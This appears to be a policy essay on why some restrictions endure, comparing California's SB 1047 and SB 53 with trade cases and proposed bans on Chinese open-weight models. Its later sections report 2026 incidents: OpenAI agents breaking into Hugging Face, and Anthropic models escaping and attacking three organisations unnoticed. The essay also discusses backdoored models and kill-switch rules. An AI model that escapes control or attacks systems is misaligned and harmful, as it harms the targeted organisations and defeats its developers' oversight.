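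Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning became permanent, so no agency could lower it. Only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, not earlier work that others had done on the model. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and they would be liable only if their model had materially enabled the harm.

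These changes largely settled the startups' worries about their own liability. They did less to protect the supply of weights, because the original developer could still be liable for what others did with a model it had published.

How much this mattered depends on what courts would have counted as reasonable care. Calvin notes that this is already the most common standard in injury law, so developers faced some of this liability anyway. If testing a model and fixing the problems found had been enough, a careful developer could have published without owing damages. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, reasonable care might have meant never publishing it. Startups would have lost a useful model, but keeping such models off the internet was part of the bill's purpose.

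### Opponents, supporters and the veto

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. In opposition letters quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in objecting to the bill's "vague language". An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

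Some opponents had more to lose than others. Meta published the weights of its models, so it faced the liability directly. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also warned about foreign competition, told officials that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones. OpenAI kept its best weights private, so fears for open weights do not explain its opposition. It argued for federal action instead, and Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical.

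Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action's director said in the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that large technology companies had long put profits ahead of the public interest. Wiener argued that safety and innovation could go together. He also said that the August amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Few companies stood to profit from SB 1047, so it had little of the commercial support that Yandle thought lasting regulation needs.

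SB 1047 still passed easily, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and that regulation should be based on empirical evidence.

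In his veto message, Newsom expressed a general concern for innovation but did not mention open weights or the costs to companies that build on them. His main objection, that the bill left out smaller models, conflicts with what the startups wanted, because covering those models would have put duties on some of them. He may have left some reasons out of the message, so the startups' lobbying could still have influenced him.

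### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around it in July 2025.

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Most of the duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both thresholds, according to San Francisco Public Press. A startup that adapts one of their models is not covered unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

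Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. They also may not punish employees in certain safety roles for reporting serious dangers.

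| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No direct ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

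Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI (Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*). The lack of new liability removed the startups' main reason to fear that developers would stop publishing weights.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further in August and September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would now have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to injury or death.

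Several companies changed their positions between the two bills, as the committee and San Francisco Public Press record.

| Organisation | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked that compliance with federal or international frameworks be enough |
| Google | Criticised it | Took no public position |
| Meta | Criticised it | Started a political fund to resist AI regulation |
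| Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Not among the registered opponents |

The heads of two AI startups, Elicit and Scorecard, praised SB 53. Wiener's office chose which endorsements to publish, so these endorsements show only that some startups were comfortable with the bill.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. The legislature had also approved SB 1047 by wide margins, so legislative support doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53.

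Startups may have been quiet about SB 53 because it placed almost no burden on downstream users. The committee's list of opponents has only nine names, none of them a startup. Open-source companies have continued to fight rules that do affect them. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in seeking changes to another California bill, which would require developers to revoke licences in some cases. Open-source licences are normally irrevocable, so this would create a problem for anyone who builds on the models. These companies' efforts make it less likely that startups were quiet about SB 53 because they had lost interest in AI policy.

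Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener had removed most of the startups' direct costs. He later signed SB 53, although the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had complained that it did not make clear who was responsible for a model that another company had substantially modified.

The expert report better explains the timing. Newsom had asked for evidence, and the report let him sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned. But it cannot explain the late cuts, because the experts had emphasised independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The final law has such a threshold and requires no audits.

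Lighter duties for large developers explain those cuts better. Most of the late changes reduced what these companies had to disclose or how much they could be fined. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

There is less evidence that growing public concern made the difference. One survey found that 70 percent of Californians supported strong AI laws, but a single survey cannot show that concern had grown. Growing concern would also have given legislators a reason to strengthen SB 53 during the summer, but they weakened it.

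The lighter duties and the report probably best explain why Newsom signed SB 53. Sparing downstream users also helped, because large developers could no longer point to hundreds of worried startups. How much it helped is unclear from the two bills, because dropping the new liability benefited both startups and large developers. A bill that required audits of large developers but left published weights alone would be a better test.

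### SB 53 in late 2026

SB 53, which became law, restricts developers much less than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model that it found to be dangerous in its own tests, as long as its published framework allows the release.

Another gap appeared in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, but a state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it, which is plausible because that bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But a report would have come after the attack, so it would not have prevented it.

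Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack. Enforcement of SB 53 is otherwise hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, noting that the state has no systematic way to check compliance.

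Since the attack, OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws on AI audits that Newsom has signed. One creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other a register of auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September Newsom also gave state agencies two months to recommend what to do about mandatory verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 contained versions of all three. If a new kill-switch rule applied to published weights, startups would have the same reason to object as they did in 2024.

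New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress could override these laws and California's. In November 2025, Republicans sought to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, which SB 53 does not. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

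The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's, but SB 53 was still in force in mid-November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the different state laws will survive the midterm elections, but that the new Congress could adopt a federal standard.

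## What made some restrictions last and others fail

A restriction is *durable* if it stays in force, officials enforce it, and exemptions do not make it ineffective. The sugar quotas have met this standard for decades. The duty on laptop screens lasted less than two years, and a general ban on Chinese open-weight models never began.

| Restriction | Who pays, and the input's share of their costs | Substitutes | Stock already in use | Organised beneficiaries | Legal authority | Concessions to users | How long it lasted |
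|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar programme | Shoppers and food makers; up to 10% of confectioners' materials | Corn syrup, for some products | None | Growers and processors | Farm law | Better timing of imports | Price supports since 1981, current import quotas since 1982 |
| Memory chip price floors | Computer makers; substantial | Few American suppliers | None | Chip makers | Trade agreement with an end date | Floors dropped at renewal | 1986 to 1991 |
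| Duty on laptop screens | Laptop makers; large | None in volume | None | A few small screen makers | Antidumping law | None | 1991 to 1993 |
| Steel tariffs of 2002 | Manufacturers; varies widely | American mills, exempt countries | None | Steelmakers and their union | Safeguard law, three-year limit | Product exclusions | 21 months |
| Steel tariffs of 2018 | Manufacturers; varies widely | American mills | None | Steelmakers and their union | National security law, no end date | Company exclusions, phased out from 2025 | Since March 2018 |
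| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Rural carriers; large | Dearer equipment | Whole networks | None prominent | Security law and FCC rules | Money for removal | Since 2019 |
| Foreign drones | Farmers, police, inspectors; large for small firms | American drones, some at three times the price | Many, which owners may keep | American drone makers, some lukewarm | Security finding and FCC list | Exemptions, grandfathering | Since December 2025 |
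| BIOSECURE Act | Drug companies; varies by drug | Other manufacturers, after years | Long contracts | None prominent | Federal purchasing law | Delay, limit to federal work | Signed December 2025, ban not yet in effect |
| DeepSeek in government | Public bodies; close to zero | American chatbots | Little | None prominent | Security and purchasing rules | Waivers | Since January 2025 |
| Proposed ban on Chinese open-weight models | Startups and larger firms; from trivial to large | Weaker open models, dearer closed ones | Many private copies | Closed developers, who publicly opposed a ban | Several considered, none used | Plan shrank to disclosure | Never began |
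| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension | Anthropic and its customers; varies | Older and rival models | Three days of use | None prominent | Export-control letter | Early return for trusted partners | 18 days |
| SB 1047 | Large developers; nothing directly for most startups | Closed models, if developers stopped publishing weights | Existing copies unaffected | None, only advocacy groups | State law | High threshold for fine-tuning | Vetoed |
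| SB 53 | Large developers; nothing for most startups | Not needed | Unaffected | Anthropic, which supported it | State law | Startups left out | Signed in 2025, still in force |

End dates and organised defenders explain more of this pattern than the size of users' losses. The losses explain little, since much the same manufacturers paid for both sets of steel tariffs. The chip floors and the 2002 tariffs had end dates, so their supporters would have had to get them renewed. The sugar programme also comes up for renewal, but its growers are strong enough to win it each time. The screen duty had no end date and still ended quickly, probably because only a few small companies wanted it. The Fable order had no organised defender outside the government and lasted 18 days.

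### Predictions from trade and how they did

The trade cases suggest that users resist more when an input is a larger share of their costs and its substitutes are worse. If the input makes up a fraction s of a firm's costs, and the cheapest adequate substitute costs a fraction p more, the firm's total costs rise by

s × p.

The hypothetical startup spent $500,000 of its $3.3 million budget on a Chinese model, so its s is 15 percent. Switching to an American open-weight model that costs 25 percent more would raise its total costs by about 4 percent, while switching to a closed model at five times the Chinese model's price would raise them by about 61 percent. For an agency that pays almost nothing for any chatbot, s × p is close to zero.

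This prediction fit DeepSeek, which officials gave up quietly, and the startups, which were first to object to a general ban, but it leaves out some switching costs. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen recognised that companies choose Chinese models for customisation as well as price. A company that switches models has to pay for that customisation again.

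The prediction did badly on Nvidia and Microsoft, which campaigned hard although replacing Chinese models would have cost them little. They sell products that customers need to run a model, such as chips and cloud computing, so cheap models raise demand for what they sell. Stout describes giving away one product to sell more of another as a familiar business strategy. In the trade cases, buyers had mostly led the opposition, so a forecast based on those cases would have underestimated the campaign of July 2026.

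Another prediction is that broad bans shrink to procurement or disclosure rules, as the BIOSECURE Act shrank to cover only federal work. The dispute over Chinese models followed this course. By 20 July, officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings instead of a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Four days later, Uren still thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. It had not done so by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American models. In November, the idea under discussion was a notice on company websites. California retreated in a similar way between SB 1047 and SB 53.

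But this shrinking mostly happened before the rules took effect. Once narrow rules were in place, officials often widened them. The FCC started by withholding subsidies for Huawei equipment, and Congress later paid carriers to remove it. The steel tariffs spread to goods made from steel, and the DeepSeek bans spread from an app on state phones to contractors' tools. The drone rules have moved in both directions, with an exemption for toys and a proposal to stop sales of some existing models. A disclosure duty could therefore lead to stricter rules. Representative Moolenaar, who wants tighter limits, called disclosure "an important step" in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

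The steel exclusions suggest that individual exemptions divide users, but no AI case has tested this properly. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back early, but their advantage lasted only four days. A licence system for Chinese models would be a better test, because DoorDash could afford the lawyers to get a licence, while a ten-person startup might not be able to.

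Grandfathering and compensation are meant to win users' consent. Compensation worked fairly well for rural carriers, whose complaints were largely about the size of the budget. Grandfathering did not placate drone owners, who would still have had to pay more for their next drone. It should placate AI companies even less. A radio may last ten years, but a company that can keep only an old version of Kimi may fall behind its competitors within months. This short life also makes removal less necessary. If most companies replace their models within two years anyway, a ban on new versions would clear out most of the old ones in that time without a $5 billion programme. No AI restriction has yet offered compensation, so its effect on AI companies' consent is also untested.

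The 2018 steel tariffs suggest that security authority lets a restriction survive loud opposition. The Fable order is a clear counterexample, since it cited national security but lasted less than three weeks. Its legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review doubts both that access to a model is an export and that the Commerce Department could have relied instead on its regular list of controlled items. Anthropic could also offer a fix and had reasons to settle, among them a planned stock market listing that a hostile government could have disrupted. The DeepSeek bans have lasted, but they faced almost no opposition. Security authority probably helps most when a president wants to keep a restriction, or inherits one and finds it easier to leave in place.

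### Where the comparison with trade breaks down

Unlike steel, an AI model can be copied, so a company can download it once and keep using it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that others can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Supporters of open weights also conceded in a July letter that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

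This lets AI users quietly ignore the rule, an option that most importers lacked. Suppose switching models would cost a company $600,000, the fine for using a banned one is $5 million, and the chance of getting caught is 5 percent. The expected fine is $250,000, so a company that cares only about money keeps the model. It would switch only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 12 percent. Large companies are easier to catch because they have more employees who might talk and more customers who might investigate. An outside developer, for example, found Kimi inside Cursor. A ban would therefore mainly affect large or scrupulous companies, and the silence of the others would be poor evidence that they had accepted it.

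Many American users also pay the foreign developer nothing. Japanese chip makers earned more per chip under the price floors, which partly compensated them for lost sales. A ban would give Moonshot no such benefit, but it would lose little immediate revenue from companies that run free copies of its model. It could lose more later because, as Sharma argues, Chinese companies hope to earn money from the products around a free model. Beijing might also retaliate for reasons unrelated to revenue.

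A ban also costs money to enforce and raises none to compensate the companies it affects. The 2002 steel tariffs brought in $650 million a year, which the government could have used to help the companies that paid them. Officials could not solve this by replacing the ban with a tariff, because a 25 percent tariff on a free download would raise nothing.

Cheap Chinese models are hard to address as a trade problem when their weights are free. Stout reads Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" as partly an accusation of dumping. The usual remedy for dumping is a duty, but officials can't charge one on free weights because there is no sale. They have to choose between much less targeted measures and doing nothing.

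### Who will defend a safety rule

The benefits of a safety rule are spread across many people, so the rule may need a backer that stands to gain a lot from it, most obviously a developer whose competitors it would restrict. That developer's support helps the rule pass but also gives opponents a reason to distrust it. The startups made this argument in their letter against a ban on Chinese models, even though OpenAI and Anthropic publicly opposed one.

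One way to judge whether a company sincerely supports a restriction is to check whether the restriction would apply to that company too. In its June statement on the Fable order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The government had blocked Anthropic's best models that same day, so the company was taking a position that could clearly harm it. That is better evidence of sincerity than support for a rule that would apply only to Moonshot.

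A rule that binds everyone can still favour the largest companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends 10 percent. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as SB 53 mostly does, but a small developer may also publish a dangerous model.

Potential victims could be less suspect backers of restrictions than companies that sell models. A bank that might lose $50 million in an AI-assisted break-in has a concentrated interest in preventing it. But so far, the security experts who organised over Fable wanted more access for defenders. They may be right, and those best placed to speak for victims may remain divided over any rule that also limits defensive tools.

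### Five designs

A restriction can last because it does very little, so durability and protective value need separate judgements.

| Design | Political durability | Protective value |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on commercial use | Low | Moderate for companies that obey, very low against criminals |
| Contractor ban | High, if limited to government work | Good for government systems, small elsewhere |
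| Disclosure duty | High | Low by itself |
| Capability threshold that ignores origin | Uncertain | Potentially the highest, but weak once weights are public |
| Support for domestic open-weight models | High | Moderate against dependence, none against misuse |

A full ban on Chinese models would provoke the most resistance before it passed. If a president adopted it with a security finding and no end date, repeal could be slow. But officials could not enforce it against private copies, so it might remain law without being a durable restriction. It would reduce the risk of backdoors and insecure code at companies that obeyed and limit long-term dependence, but it would do almost nothing to stop criminals who download the same weights.

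A contractor ban should last much longer. The government can enforce it through contracts, and companies that dislike it can usually keep a separate product for private customers. It would protect the systems where sabotage would do the most harm, particularly if it covers the tools that contractors use to write government software. Extending it to everything a contractor does would affect thousands of suppliers and provoke much of the resistance that a full ban would. Even a narrow ban would need a way to identify renamed models, since a contractor could otherwise break the rule by accident. The committee chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", which IANS describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

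A disclosure rule would be easy to keep in place because it costs most companies little. A government could use it to learn early how widely companies use Chinese weights and act before replacing them became expensive, although a notice on Airbnb's website would not make Qwen any safer. A bill of materials would be more useful than a public notice, because a hospital's software buyers can act on technical details that its patients would not read.

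A capability threshold would apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as build complete cyberattack tools by itself, wherever its developer is based. The Atlantic Council favours this kind of neutrality in federal law. *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, in Just Security, describes a near consensus among industry and government on testing frontier models before and after release. It cites a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

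It is easier to agree on testing models than on what should happen to a model that fails. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, explains that NIST can already publish standards for models of any origin but cannot make them binding. A voluntary standard would probably last, because developers could ignore results they disliked. A binding standard would need a new law, and domestic developers whose models might fail would oppose it. Anthropic said that if the government's objection to Fable were applied across the industry, it would essentially halt new frontier models. Every developer would oppose a threshold that strict.

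Most downstream users would have little reason to oppose a restriction with a high threshold at first. Kimi K2.6 can check routine code without being among the most dangerous models, so such a restriction might not affect DoorDash. But cheap models keep getting more capable. If the threshold stays fixed, ordinary business tools will eventually cross it, and a rule that once affected only a few developers will start to burden the businesses that use those tools. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as defences improve, but raising it merely because many products now exceed it would remove the protection.

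A threshold would protect much less against published weights than against hosted models, because an American rule can stop American companies from hosting the weights but cannot take them from an attacker. If the rule in practice stopped only American developers from publishing, it could also push users toward foreign models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the signatories of the July letter raised this danger.

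Support for American open-weight models is the easiest option politically. If Congress spent $1 billion a year, it would cost each American about $3, while ten developers could receive $100 million each. Those developers would have a strong reason to defend the programme, as sugar growers defend theirs, and downstream users would welcome it. Developers of closed models might object to subsidised competition. There are American models to build on, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam.

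A subsidy for American open models would offer mostly indirect protection. Companies with a good American substitute would depend less on China and lose less from a later contractor ban. An essay in Just Security on competition with China adds that many governments and universities will build on open models whatever Washington does, so closing down American models would push those users to Chinese ones. This is a good argument about influence, but it doesn't address misuse. Criminals can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too, and a subsidy without safety tests could put more dangerous models into circulation.

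### Selected cases and sudden incidents

These judgements rest on cases that are famous partly because users fought back. The screen duty ended within two years, while the average American antidumping duty lasts 12 years. Anyone who studied only the screen dispute would badly overestimate what users can achieve. The studies across hundreds of industries partly correct for this bias, but they cover tariffs, not software bans.

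The TikTok ban, a case from outside the group, is further evidence against relying on security authority alone. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but according to the newsletter polispandit, the ban worked for only one weekend, while app stores complied, before the president suspended it by memo. It then went unenforced for a year, until a joint venture emerged to satisfy the law's demand for a sale. How long a restriction remains law is therefore a poor measure of its durability.

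The AI cases are few and not independent. The dispute over Chinese models began within weeks of the Fable suspension, under the same administration, so the same officials' dislike of regulation may have influenced both. Under a different president, resistance from the same users could have different results. The prediction about security authority is the weakest, and the one about cost and substitutes is the safest because it is based on what companies stand to lose and has support from many industries.

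A serious incident could also change the politics quickly. The earlier hypothetical safety rule cut the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident by one percentage point, which was worth about 90 cents to each American. If a disaster convinced people that the rule would cut the chance by ten points, it would be worth about $9, still far too little to make anyone pay for a lobbyist. An incident would have to change policy through votes, news coverage and officials' fear of blame, which can move a government without organised lobbying.

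The incidents of 2026 had only a small effect on restrictions on foreign models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a federal AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic later disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked three organisations. Neither company had noticed its models' attacks while they were happening. Since both developers are American, these events strengthen the case for rules that apply regardless of a model's origin. The attacks on South Korean banks, in which the hacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, had not led to an American ban by mid-November.

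An attack that did great damage in the United States could have a much larger effect, especially if investigators traced it to a backdoor in a Chinese model that an American company was running. Resistance from downstream users might then collapse, because few companies would want to defend the model in public. If criminals had instead downloaded the weights and used the model themselves, a ban on commercial use would be a poor response, but frightened legislators might pass one anyway. Users could regain their influence once the alarm faded, but by then they would need to get the law repealed, unless it had an end date.
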